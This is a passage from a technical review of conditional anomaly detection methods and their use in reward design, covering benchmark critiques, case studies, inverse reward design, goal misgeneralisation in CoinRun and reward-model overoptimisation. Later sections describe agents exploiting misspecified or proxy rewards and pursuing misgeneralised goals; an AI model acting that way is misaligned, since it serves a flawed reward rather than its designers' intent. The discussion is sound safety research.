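Li and colleagues tested Flow-CAD on 20 datasets, including the same five. They made seven altered versions of each dataset and compared Flow-CAD with 13 other detectors. If a table had several behaviour features, they shifted each one by a separate random amount in every chosen record.

Flow-CAD had the best average rank for PR AUC, at 1.9 out of 14. QCAD followed at 2.3, and HBOS, the best detector that doesn't use context, was far behind at 6.35. Ranks don't show how large the differences are. Averaged over the 20 datasets, PR AUC was about 0.84 for Flow-CAD and 0.82 for QCAD. Flow-CAD scored higher on 13 datasets, but QCAD won some of the others by a wide margin, such as 0.68 to 0.44 on noise measurements from aircraft wings. Each had the larger area under the ROC curve on ten datasets.

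Zhong Li and Matthijs van Leeuwen worked on both leading methods, Flow-CAD and QCAD, and the datasets and injection procedure come from the QCAD project. Li and colleagues rewrote QCAD for this comparison instead of running the original program, which could have put QCAD at a disadvantage. However, their QCAD results closely match those of Bindini and colleagues on the four datasets where both groups altered the same single feature.

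A method labelled "CAD", with a citation to Song and colleagues, had an average rank of 4.1 in the comparison. It is a joint Gaussian mixture with five components, scored by conditional density. Song and colleagues' method uses linked mixtures instead, so this result doesn't show how well their method would have done.

Some of the rivals' PR AUC values are also misleading. On a dataset of ocean measurements, one detector has a PR AUC of 0.51 even though the area under its ROC curve is 0.50 and only about 1% of its top-ranked records are anomalies, no better than chance. The likely cause is that it gave nearly every record the same score. The precision-recall curve then consists of two end points, and joining them with a straight line gives an area of

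(1 + p) / 2,

where p is the share of anomalies. With p = 0.01, this is 0.505. The same formula reproduces that detector's results on three other datasets, on all of which it ranks above HBOS. This hardly affects the comparison between Flow-CAD and QCAD, but it makes some weak detectors look much better than random.

### Opposite results on the same shellfish

The two sets of experiments seem to contradict each other on Abalone. Bindini and colleagues shifted only the number of rings and used the other features as context. Li and colleagues used sex, length, diameter and height as context and shifted the number of rings and the four weights. The table gives the PR AUC of the five detectors both groups tested.

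| Detector | Only rings shifted | Five features shifted |
|---|---|---|
| QCAD | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| ROCOD | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Isolation forest | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Histogram-based score | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Shifting five features makes the anomalies much easier to find. A single shift has a 25% chance of exceeding 0.4, but the chance that at least one of five exceeds it is about 76%. The four weights also describe parts of the same animal, so they normally rise and fall together. Shifting each one independently puts the altered record in an empty region of the data, where LOF can detect it without using context.

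The two groups also trained their detectors differently, since only Bindini and colleagues scored each record with a model trained on other records. This seems to have mattered little, because on the four other shared datasets, where both groups shifted one feature, their results for the five detectors in the table differ by at most 0.04. The number of shifted features therefore more likely explains the difference on Abalone. Scoring Flow-CAD on its training data could still improve its results, or worsen them if it learns the anomalies. The comparison can't settle this because Bindini and colleagues did not test Flow-CAD.

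The close agreement does allow a rough comparison of the two leading methods, which neither group tested against each other.

| Dataset | Flow-CAD | Normalcy score | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Synchronous machines | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fish toxicity | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Yachts | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

Neither Flow-CAD nor the normalcy score is clearly better. On the concrete dataset, Flow-CAD's result had a standard deviation of 0.14 across its seven runs, twice its lead over the normalcy score. The Z-score is close to both methods on two of the four datasets and far behind on the yachts dataset. It should have been among the 13 methods compared with Flow-CAD.

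Tables with many behaviour features hardly test the use of context. Five of Li and colleagues' datasets have six or more, and HBOS came first on four of them, with a PR AUC of at least 0.98. HBOS checks each feature separately, so it ignores the context and the relationships between features. It probably succeeded because many medical and environmental measurements bunch near the bottom of their range, so any downward shift produces a value lower than almost all the others. If a record has eight such features, the chance that none of them moves down is 1 in 256. The eight datasets with a single behaviour feature provide much better evidence that context helps. On those, HBOS scored between 0.09 and 0.31, while Flow-CAD averaged about 0.73 and QCAD 0.69.

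### A mismatch that only three features reveal

Li and colleagues also built an artificial test in which no single behaviour feature or pair of features reveals the anomaly. The test has three behaviour features and two contexts. The number of features with negative values is always even in one context and always odd in the other. Each feature is negative half the time in both contexts, so its average is the same in both.

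In one test, Flow-CAD was trained on 800 records, 5% of which had the wrong context. It then scored 800 new records, each once with the right context and once with the wrong one. In all seven runs, it gave every record a higher anomaly score with the wrong context. A neural network that predicted only the average behaviour was right 46% of the time. Versions of Flow-CAD that treated the features separately or ignored the context were right about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

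A detector that scores each feature separately and adds the results can't exceed 75% on this test. The eight combinations of positive and negative values form two groups of four. Within each group, the differences between the wrong-context and right-context scores add up to zero, so at least one of the four differences must be zero or have the wrong sign. QCAD adds separate scores, so this limit applies to it too, although Li and colleagues did not include it.

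These records are new, so Flow-CAD cannot have succeeded by memorising them. The test shows that it can learn a relationship that simpler scores cannot represent. It provides no evidence about how often real faults take this form, and Li and colleagues chose the pattern because it defeats methods that treat features separately.

### Anomalies with existing labels

*Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data* uses datasets that already label cases such as malicious events on a computer network or people who cross some demographic threshold, so it doesn't need artificial shifts.

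| Method tested | Anomalies | Training data | Records scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalcy score | One feature shifted | Most of the table, including anomalies | The rest of the table |
| Flow-CAD | All behaviour features shifted | The whole table, including anomalies | The same table |
| Conditional autoencoder | Existing labels | Normal records only | New records of both kinds |

Training on normal records only makes the task easier, so an analyst with an unchecked log would probably get worse results.

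The conditional autoencoder's area under the ROC curve averaged 0.797, compared with 0.769 for the best of seven published detectors that don't use context. But some of those detectors did much better than it on particular datasets. On one set of network attacks, it scored 0.639 and the best rival scored 0.939. The paper is also inconsistent about this dataset. One table lists the context the method chose as whether the user had logged in as a guest, but another lists no context and a score of 0.674, which would raise the average to 0.801.

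The paper also reports results using the best context feature for each dataset. The average rises to 0.839, and four different kinds of conditional model improve on their versions without context by between 4% and 12%. However, the paper picks the best feature by its score on the test data, so these gains are upper limits. For example, one census table has 38 features. If every choice of context were useless and changed the score only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of the 38 would still look about 0.02 better than no context. All the experiments also use one fixed random seed and one division of the data, so they can't show how much the scores would vary by chance.

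Existing labels are more realistic than random shifts, but they may not mark contextual anomalies. Several of the datasets were made for classification, and their "anomalies" are the members of a rare class. A person can belong to a rare class without behaving unusually for their circumstances, so a contextual model that doesn't flag them may be correct under the definition by p(y | x).

### Anomalies are rarer in practice

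In Li and colleagues' tables, between 0.8% and 10% of the records are anomalies. Real faults can be much rarer, which greatly reduces precision. Suppose a detector finds 80% of anomalies and wrongly flags 1% of normal records. If 5% of records are anomalies, about 81% of its alarms are correct. If only one record in 5,000 is an anomaly, fewer than 2% are correct. The area under the ROC curve is the same in both cases, so a fleet manager can't tell from a result of 0.97 how many false alarms to expect.

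### A diameter of 40 millimetres

In their study of the aorta, Bindini and colleagues trained the normalcy score on the 1,110 normal subjects and tested it on 351 patients with a bicuspid aortic valve, which has two flaps instead of three and often occurs with a widened aorta. The normalcy score separated patients with widened aortas from the others better than QCAD and ROCOD did. The differences were too large to plausibly be due to chance (p < 0.001).

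However, the study counts an aorta as widened if its diameter reaches 40 mm, a threshold from medical guidelines. This label ignores age, sex and body size, so ranking patients by diameter alone would give a perfect score. A small woman with a 38 mm aorta may be far above normal for her size but is labeled healthy, while a very large man with a 41 mm aorta may be close to normal for his but is labeled as a case to find. A detector loses points for ranking her above him, even though conditional methods are meant to make that kind of correction.

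The normalcy score may have done best because it followed the raw diameter more closely, because it adjusted for body size more accurately, or both. Bindini and colleagues used the threshold only to evaluate their method, but this doesn't make the label a better measure of what is normal for each patient. Records of which patients later suffered a tear in the aorta would provide a fairer test.

### A year of readings from a transformer

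*On-Line Conditional Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Data for Transformer Monitoring* (Catterson, McArthur and Moss, 2010) applied Song and colleagues' linked mixtures to a large electricity transformer near the end of its design life. Old transformers often develop harmless peculiarities, such as a raised but stable level of hydrogen in the oil, so engineers care more about changes than absolute levels. The context features were the weather and the electrical load, and the behaviour features were the oil's temperature, moisture and hydrogen content.

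Song and colleagues suggested setting the threshold by estimating what share of the training data is anomalous. Catterson and colleagues had a reading every five minutes, so even an estimate of 1% would have meant about three alarms a day, which they considered far too many. They trained the model on two months of normal operation and chose a much lower threshold after looking at results from the following 12 months. Over that year, the method flagged 21 readings. All came from faulty sensors or errors in recording the data, and the utility found no fault in the transformer itself.

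The small number of alarms is encouraging, but Catterson and colleagues used the same 12 months to set the threshold and to report the result. The data also contained no real fault, so the study can't show whether the method would detect one. The alarms they describe in detail didn't require much context. One reading gave the oil temperature as −95°C, and others gave moisture levels of around 10 parts per million or less, when this transformer's normal range was 55 to 95. A simple range check fitted to this transformer would probably have caught them.

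Catterson and colleagues also added a rule for unfamiliar contexts. If the model gives the weather and load a probability of zero, the system raises no alarm, because it has no basis for judging the oil. The rule applied to 77 readings during the year. Faulty sensors caused all 38 of those in March, including an air temperature of 19,140°C. The rule prevents false alarms about the transformer, but it also leaves broken weather sensors unreported, which a separate alarm for improbable contexts would have avoided.

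### One truck with an oil leak

In *Case Study*, Bussey, Nenadic and colleagues tried to detect a real oil leak in a commercial truck. The truck had run with the leak for two days, and its oil pressure fell steadily during the final journey. Normal pressure depends on the engine's speed. The manufacturer recommends at least 150 kPa when the engine is idling and at least 300 kPa above 1,100 revolutions per minute. A check on pressure alone would have missed the leak if it used the lower limit. With the higher limit, it would have caught the leak only in the last few minutes and might have raised false alarms whenever the engine idled.

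They compared three regression models, which predict pressure from engine speed and oil temperature, with two models that treat all three signals alike. They trained all five on two weeks of normal driving. For each model, they set the lowest threshold that gave no false alarms during five months of normal driving after the repair. The table shows how long before the failure each model raised the alarm in the final journey.

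| Model | Treatment of the signals | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Table of average pressures | Predicts pressure | 2.9 hours |
| Boosted regression trees | Predicts pressure | 2.9 hours |
| Neural network | Predicts pressure | 2.7 hours |
| Gaussian mixture | All signals alike | 1.6 hours |
| Replicator neural network | All signals alike | 1.1 hours |
| Truck's own fault codes | Built-in rules | 0.1 hours |

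The regression models gave the longest warnings. The table of averages was one of the two best and also the simplest. It divides speed and temperature into ten bands each, stores the average pressure for each combination, and calculates a Z-score using a single spread. Training took about a second.

The Gaussian mixture was unreliable. With some random starting points, it gave no warning at all, and the mixtures that fitted the training data best were among the failures. In the failed mixtures, one component had spread so widely that even the abnormally low pressures counted as close to it. Bussey and colleagues therefore added a test that rejects mixtures with an overly broad component, and it removed 7 of the 20 mixtures.

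The researchers attribute the regression models' advantage to a little engineering knowledge, that pressure depends on speed and temperature. This fits the argument for separating behaviour from context, but the two kinds of model also calculated their scores differently, so the separation may not explain the whole gap. The researchers also chose the neural network's size by how early it detected this same leak, which makes its result look better than it would on a new fault. All five models raised their first alarm about 19 hours before the failure, during the previous day's driving. By then the truck's operators already knew about the leak and were occasionally adding oil.

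## Why does the distinction matter for a designed reward?

A designer writes a reward function with certain situations in mind and usually tests it only in those. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the designed reward as evidence about the intended one, not as its definition. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward includes no penalty for it, and the robot may drive into it. Because none of her tests contained lava, a reward that penalised it would have produced the same behaviour in all of them, so the tests can't show which reward she wanted.

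### Working back to the intended reward

The method assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares the robot crosses. Let w be a list of candidate weights for the intended reward and w̃ the weights the designer wrote. The probability that w is correct is then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior probability of w. The list φ̃ contains the average feature totals that an agent collects in the training environment when it follows the designed reward, so w·φ̃ is the value of that behaviour if w is the intended reward. A higher β means the designer is better at choosing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

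Suppose she could have written only two rewards. If w is the intended reward, one of them leads to a route worth 10 points and the other to a route worth 8. With β = 1, she would write the better one with probability e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e⁸), or 0.88. Under another candidate, both routes might be worth 10 points, and the probability would be 0.5. Writing the first reward is therefore evidence for w over the other candidate. Adding 100 points to both routes doesn't change the probabilities, because Z(w) grows by the same factor as the numerator.

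No route in the training environment crosses lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in every term of this calculation. Two candidates that differ only in that weight therefore have the same likelihood. If the weights are independent under the prior, the agent remains exactly as uncertain about the lava weight as it was before.

### Two kinds of novelty in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass and target squares. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured how often robots entered lava, comparing those that took the designed reward literally with those that inferred a range of possible rewards and planned cautiously.

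In one experiment, lava had its own indicator, which was always zero in training. This is context novelty, since the terrain itself is new. Another experiment used two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. Each reading was familiar, but the combination had never occurred, so it is a conditional anomaly. If the designed reward relied on the sensor that read "target", a robot that followed the reward literally could head for the lava. The training data determine only the combined weight of the two sensors, so a reward based on the other sensor is just as likely. The cautious robot went to a square that both sensors read as a target.

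A harder version removed the terrain indicators and gave the robot 50 numbers describing each square. The designed reward was +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, the researchers fitted a linear regression to 1,000 examples of these three terrains, so lava's reward was whatever the regression happened to predict. The cautious robot still avoided lava better than the literal one. All methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could easily mistake at least one lava square for a target.

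The only new terrain in Lavaland is harmful, however, so a robot that avoided everything new, without inferring anything about rewards, would also have stayed out of the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

### Ice at a single speed

The same reasoning applies to the driving log. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Let v be the speed divided by 100, so that 40 km/h is 0.4, and suppose the intended reward per minute on ice is

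w₁v + w₂ + w₃v.

The weight w₁ rewards progress, and tests on dry roads have shown that it is 10. The weight w₂ is a fixed bonus or penalty for being on ice, and w₃ changes the value of speed there. The designed reward has no terms for ice, which amounts to setting w₂ and w₃ to zero. The designer tested ice only on a track where every car drove at 40 km/h, and she was satisfied with the reward of 4 points. Those tests show only that w₂ + 0.4w₃ = 0.

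This simplifies inverse reward design, which learns from the behaviour a reward produces rather than from values the designer approves. But the same gap remains. If w₂ is 8 and w₃ is −20, the reward is still 4 points at 40 km/h, but it falls to 2 at 60 km/h and −0.5 at 85 km/h. A designer who wanted this reward would have noticed nothing wrong on the track.

Suppose that before the tests, w₂ and w₃ had independent normal priors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls this kind of doubt specification uncertainty. Given enough time, the designer could work out what she wants at every speed on ice, but she hasn't yet done so. Since w₂ must equal −0.4w₃, the reward is

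10v + w₃(v − 0.4),

and the standard deviation of w₃ falls to 10 / √(1 + 0.4²), or about 9.3. The standard deviation of the reward is therefore about 9.3 × |v − 0.4|.

| Speed on ice | Designed reward | Standard deviation of the intended reward | Reward two standard deviations lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 42 km/h | 4.2 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 60 km/h | 6.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 85 km/h | 8.5 | 4.2 | 0.1 |

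The average speed on ice in the second driving log is also 40 km/h, so |v − 0.4| is the size of the residual divided by 100. In this example, a larger residual means the agent knows less about the reward. Checking road and speed separately would not reveal the problem, because the designer tested ice and also tested 85 km/h on dry roads.

### Planning for a bad case

Even an agent that is correctly uncertain about w₃ will drive as fast as it can on ice if it maximises the expected reward. The expected value of w₃ is zero, so the expected reward on ice is 10v, the same as the designed reward.

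Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of possible weights from the posterior and choose the route ξ with the best worst case:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of [min over sampled w of w·φ(ξ)].

The last column of the table shows roughly what the worst of 30 samples would give. This value is highest at 40 km/h, the speed the designer tested, so the cautious agent keeps to that speed. The agent has no reason to go slower, since 20 km/h is as far from the tested speed as 60 km/h and makes less progress.

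This protection can fail if there are too few samples. The agent holds back only if at least one sample has a w₃ below −10, and about 14% of samples do. With ten samples, there is a 22% chance that none do, and the car then accelerates.

The agent can apply one sample of the weights to a whole route, or it can pick the worst sample separately at each step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version much more robust. If a route crosses three new terrains and 14% of samples penalise each one independently, only about 0.3% penalise all three. A single sample therefore usually understates how bad the whole route could be, but the step-by-step version can use a different sample for each terrain.

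### A flood needs its own score

Suppose the designer never considered floods. The reward on a flooded road is 10v + w₄ + w₅v, and no test has provided any information about w₄ or w₅. If both have a prior standard deviation of 10, the standard deviation of the reward is 10√(1 + v²), which is at least 10 at every speed.

| Car | Road in the designer's tests? | Deviations from the road's mean speed | Standard deviation of the intended reward |
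|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h, icy | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 85 km/h, icy | Yes | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| 25 km/h, flooded | No | 0 | 10.3 |
| 50 km/h, flooded | No | 5.0 | 11.2 |

A conditional test doesn't flag the car doing 25 km/h in the flood, but the agent knows far less about the reward there than about the reward for doing 85 km/h on ice. The five flooded records in the log show how people drive through water, but not whether the designer considered floods when she wrote the reward. So the agent needs a record of the designer's tests as well as a log of normal driving. In the test record, p(flood) is zero, so p(speed | flood) is undefined and only a score for the context can flag the flood.

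A joint score would also flag the flood, but it would not show how the agent should respond. On ice, the agent can return to a well-tested state by slowing to 40 km/h. In the flood, no change of speed makes the reward much more certain, so the agent has to avoid the road or ask a person for help. It should take a dry road at 90 km/h for 9 points if it can, because the expected reward for crossing the flood at 25 km/h, minus two standard deviations, is about −18.

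If the water has already risen around the car, caution alone can produce strange results. An agent that maximizes the reward two standard deviations below its expected value would drive at about 58 km/h, because the uncertainty about how being in a flood affects the reward is so large that driving faster hardly increases the total uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that worst-case planning needs a reference point for this reason. If the agent compares each speed with standing still in the same water, w₄ cancels out and the best choice is to stop. But stopping could also be a mistake in rising water. In Lavaland, the average features from training worked best as the reference, though they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

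The two scores remain useful after the designer has tested every road. Suppose she rates n cars on a road, each with a random error of one point, and the intended reward on that road is a straight line in speed. The usual regression formula, ignoring the prior, gives the standard error of the reward as

√(1 + Z²) / √n,

where Z is the car's Z-score among the speeds she rated. The number of ratings, n, reflects how well she has covered the context, and Z measures how unusual the behaviour is within it. If she rated every car in the log, the standard error would be 0.07 for 40 km/h on ice, 0.40 for 85 km/h on ice and 0.45 for 25 km/h in the flood. The careful driver in the flood would still have the least certain reward of the three.

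### Asking the designer

An agent can plan cautiously, and it can also help the designer find the gaps in her tests. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets her write a separate reward for each environment, then combines these rewards by treating each as an observation of the one she intends. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has her compare possible rewards to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

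In practice, an engineer writes a reward, finds a case where it fails, revises it and repeats. The method in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) treats each revision as evidence that is valid only for the environments tested so far, then proposes the environment expected to give the most information about the intended reward. In a simplified driving task, where a car has to merge into the left lane among other cars and obstacles, the designed rewards improved more quickly with this method than without it, and the proposed environments tended to be ones where the current reward failed.

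In the driving example, suppose the designer can rate a new test with an error of one point. A test on ice at 42 km/h would leave the standard deviation of the reward at 85 km/h almost unchanged, at 4.1. A test at 60 km/h would reduce it to 2.0, and one at 85 km/h to 1.0. The most anomalous speed is therefore the most informative to test. However, a test at 85 km/h on ice would provide about 2.1 bits of information about the weights, compared with about 3.4 for a test at 25 km/h in a flood, so the method would select the flood test first.

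It can only do so if the set of candidate environments includes floods. He and Dragan note that their method works best when the environments available during development cover everything the robot will meet later. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses features that first appear after deployment. The agent receives new environments in batches, asks the designer questions about each batch and plans cautiously while it is still learning. This helps if a batch includes a flood, but the agent still has to recognise that the reward does not cover the flood.

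*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) takes a less cautious approach to rewards that a robot has learned from demonstrations. Such a reward may assign an arbitrary value to an object that was not in the training data. A language model infers the purpose of the demonstrations, such as "pack art supplies", and replaces each new object with a training object that serves the same purpose, so the robot evaluates modelling clay as if it were a paintbrush. Objects that don't matter to the task go into a "distractor" class. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or wording.

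This could solve the pot-of-gold problem, because a useful new object would no longer look dangerous just because it is new. But if the language model treated a flood as an ordinary wet road, the agent would confidently apply the wrong reward. The method also leaves continuous quantities, such as the robot's position, unchanged. A similar system for cars might match an unfamiliar road to a familiar one, yet fail to detect that the car is driving on a familiar road at an untested speed.

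*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) aims to weaken learning wherever the designed reward is likely to be wrong. It measures a policy's misalignment as the average absolute difference between the designed and intended rewards over the states the agent visits. This average can be small even when the difference is large in a rare context. In the driving example, the expected difference at 85 km/h on ice is about 3.3 points, but if the agent spends only 2% of its time there and the reward is correct elsewhere, the average is 0.07.

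There may also be a limit to what questions can achieve. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure the information a designed reward contains about the intended one, in bits. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed reward based on outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies impractically many bits. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe. In the driving example, a car that can't exceed 42 km/h on ice never reaches the speeds where the designed reward might be badly wrong. The theorem concerns a fixed reward, so it doesn't directly settle what happens if the agent keeps asking questions and revising its reward.

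### When novelty is a poor guide to reward errors

The residual tracks uncertainty on ice only because the intended reward may weight speed differently there. If the designer knew that w₃ was zero, her test at 40 km/h would also determine w₂, and the agent would know the reward at 85 km/h exactly. That speed would still be 5.6 standard deviations above average, but the anomaly would be irrelevant to the reward.

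Most new combinations are probably of this kind. Thirty yes/no features have more than a billion combinations, and a log of 10,000 records can contain at most about one in 100,000 of them. An agent that stopped for every new combination would rarely act. A reward with one weight for each feature and one for each pair of features has only 465 weights, so tests that cover the pairs can determine the reward for many combinations that nobody has seen. Unlike a penalty on unfamiliar actions, worst-case planning can let the agent ignore novelty that doesn't change the reward, but only if the agent knows which features and pairs matter.

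The assumed form of the reward can also hide uncertainty. If the designer approved the exact rewards at 30 and 50 km/h on ice, those two values would determine both weights of the straight-line model and leave no uncertainty about the reward at 85 km/h. But if the intended reward drops sharply at the speed where tyres lose their grip, the line will be wrong there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly say that the method needs a prior that includes a good approximation of the intended reward.

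Conversely, the designed reward can be wrong in the most ordinary states. A reward for distance covered might encourage cars to follow each other too closely on dry roads. If the fleet's drivers already do this, neither the context score nor the conditional score will flag it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows how much damage a small error can do, using an artificial test that adds a bonus to just three combinations of state and action. In three versions of the test, the policies that were best under the altered reward ranked at only the 12th, 17th and 19th percentiles under the true one. The bonuses were chosen to produce poor policies, so the test doesn't show how common such errors are. But an error like this could affect common combinations as well as rare ones.

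### A coin in the middle of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe another failure involving familiar features in a new arrangement. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in random places after training, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

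The agent had seen coins and the middle of a level before, but never a coin in the middle. If x is the position in the level and y is whether a coin is present, a coin in the middle is a conditional anomaly. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained this way still got the coin in 59.13% of levels. However, a baseline for getting the coin merely in passing was 55.50%, so the 59.13% is poor evidence that the agent was looking for the coin.

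The reward was not mistaken here, as it was in the flood. The game would have given 10 points for the coin wherever it was, as the designers wanted, but the agent had learned to move right, a goal that worked equally well in training. The agent in CoinRun earns a low designed reward because it pursues the wrong goal, whereas an agent on ice can earn a high one by doing something the designer doesn't want. Langosco and colleagues stress that the CoinRun failure, called goal misgeneralisation, can happen "even if the reward function is perfectly specified".

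More varied training reduces goal misgeneralisation, which fell greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why rare examples may not be enough. If the two goals lead to different behaviour in only 1% of training levels, an agent that always pursues the wrong one loses at most 1% of the maximum possible reward. Training that stops within 1% of the best result can therefore leave the wrong goal in place. They propose training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, which would include those with a misplaced coin.

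This remedy requires the reward to be correct in the unusual levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. It can teach an agent to fetch a misplaced coin because the game rewards fetching it. If a driving reward ignores water, more practice in floods would only make the agent better at driving in a way the designer doesn't want.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could use an anomaly detector to detect the misplaced coin and ask an expert agent for help. They used Deep-SVDD, which learns to map normal inputs close to a single point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. They applied it to the game's images and to the agent's internal representation of them. Both versions did better than an agent that received no help, but neither clearly beat asking at random moments. Methods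 based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action did worse than random requests, and mostly triggered requests at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin.

The images did contain enough information to do better. When Trinh and colleagues trained a helper directly on the test levels, it asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A helper that received only the agent's internal representation asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges instead, apparently because the representation did not include the coin, and a detector can't find an anomaly in a feature missing from its input.

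The whole-image detector may have failed for a different reason. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin takes up too few pixels compared with the background, ground and monsters. Deep-SVDD also gives every part of the image the same role. The designer knows that the reward depends on the coin, and could instead test whether a coin is normal at each position in the level. Trinh and colleagues did not try this.

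## Does keeping an agent to familiar actions prevent reward errors?

A designer who can't predict where her reward will be wrong can still keep the agent close to behaviour that already works, such as ordinary driving. Training methods often do this by discouraging actions that are unusual for the agent's current state. This is in effect a conditional anomaly test, with the state as the context and the action as the behaviour.

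A policy, written π(a | s), is the conditional distribution of actions a given the state s. The occupancy measure, μ(s, a), is the share of time the agent spends in state s taking action a, usually with less weight on the distant future. The two are related in the same way as the conditional and joint distributions of speed and road:

μ(s, a) = μ(s) π(a | s).

Ignoring how rare the road was helped in the driving log, because the driver didn't cause the flood. But an agent's actions affect which states it reaches next, and a limit on π(a | s) alone doesn't account for this.

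### Learning from a fixed log

An agent can learn from a log of other people's driving without driving itself. A common method estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Each recorded step leads from s to a next state s′ and earns a reward r, which gives a target for the estimate:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over all actions a′,

where γ is slightly below 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. The maximum includes actions that nobody took in s′, and the network has to guess their value. Suppose ten untried actions are each worth 5 points, and the guesses have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest guess will then average about 6.5. The agent prefers that action only because the network overrated it, and the target passes the error back to earlier states.

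*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls this extrapolation error. An agent that is free to drive would try the overrated action, see the result and correct its estimate, but an agent with only a log cannot. In one of the paper's experiments with a simulated robot, two agents used the same learning algorithm and the same data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. An agent that learned from an expert's records also failed, because it soon preferred actions the expert had not taken.

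BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) trains a conditional autoencoder to generate candidate actions that are likely in a given state. It adjusts each candidate slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value. With one candidate and no adjustment, BCQ imitates the logged behaviour. As the number of candidates and the size of the adjustments grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning. BCQ also trains two value networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate, which discourages actions that lead to unfamiliar states. It matched or beat the logged behaviour in every test, including one where the demonstrator acted at random 30% of the time.

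BCQ can correct bad estimates of the designed reward, but not errors in the reward itself. Suppose again that 2% of drivers take icy roads at dry-road speeds, and that BCQ samples ten candidate speeds. About 18% of the time, at least one of the ten will be reckless, and BCQ will choose a reckless speed because the designed reward is higher for faster driving. The agent then drives recklessly about nine times as often as the people in the log, even though it only uses actions that the log contains.

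### Unlikely responses to a prompt

Developers of chatbots use a similar constraint. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, and the language model then learns to write responses that score highly. The prompt is the state and the response is the action. To stop the language model from moving too far from its original behaviour, developers subtract a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

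KL = average of [log π(a | s) − log π₀(a | s)],

where π₀ is the original model, π is the new one, and the average is over the new model's responses. The term −log π₀(a | s) is the rarity of the response given the prompt, the same conditional score as before. If the original model gave some response with probability 0.001 and the new one gives it half the time, that response adds 0.5 × log 500, or about 3.1, to the divergence. The rarity of the prompt itself adds nothing.

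The policy with the highest average reward after subtracting λ times the KL divergence is

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) exp(R(s, a) / λ),

where R is the reward. To apply this to the driving log, treat speed as the action and use the designed reward of 0.1 points per km/h. With λ = 1, the average speed rises from 40 to 46.4 km/h on ice and from 90 to 112.5 km/h on dry roads, while the spread stays the same. The increase is proportional to the variance of normal speeds, so the penalty allows more change where drivers already differ more. With λ = 0.2, the average on ice would be 72 km/h. The penalty therefore keeps the agent to familiar speeds only if λ is large enough, and the log doesn't show how large that is.

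Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this kind of training can go before it does harm. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled the data used to train smaller proxy reward models. As a language model trained against a proxy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score was close to

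d (α − β log d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. By this formula, the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and is back at its starting value once the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large as at the peak.

At a given divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score, so it acted much like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings, and they warn against using KL to compare optimisation methods. A change unrelated to the reward can increase the divergence without affecting either score, and a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

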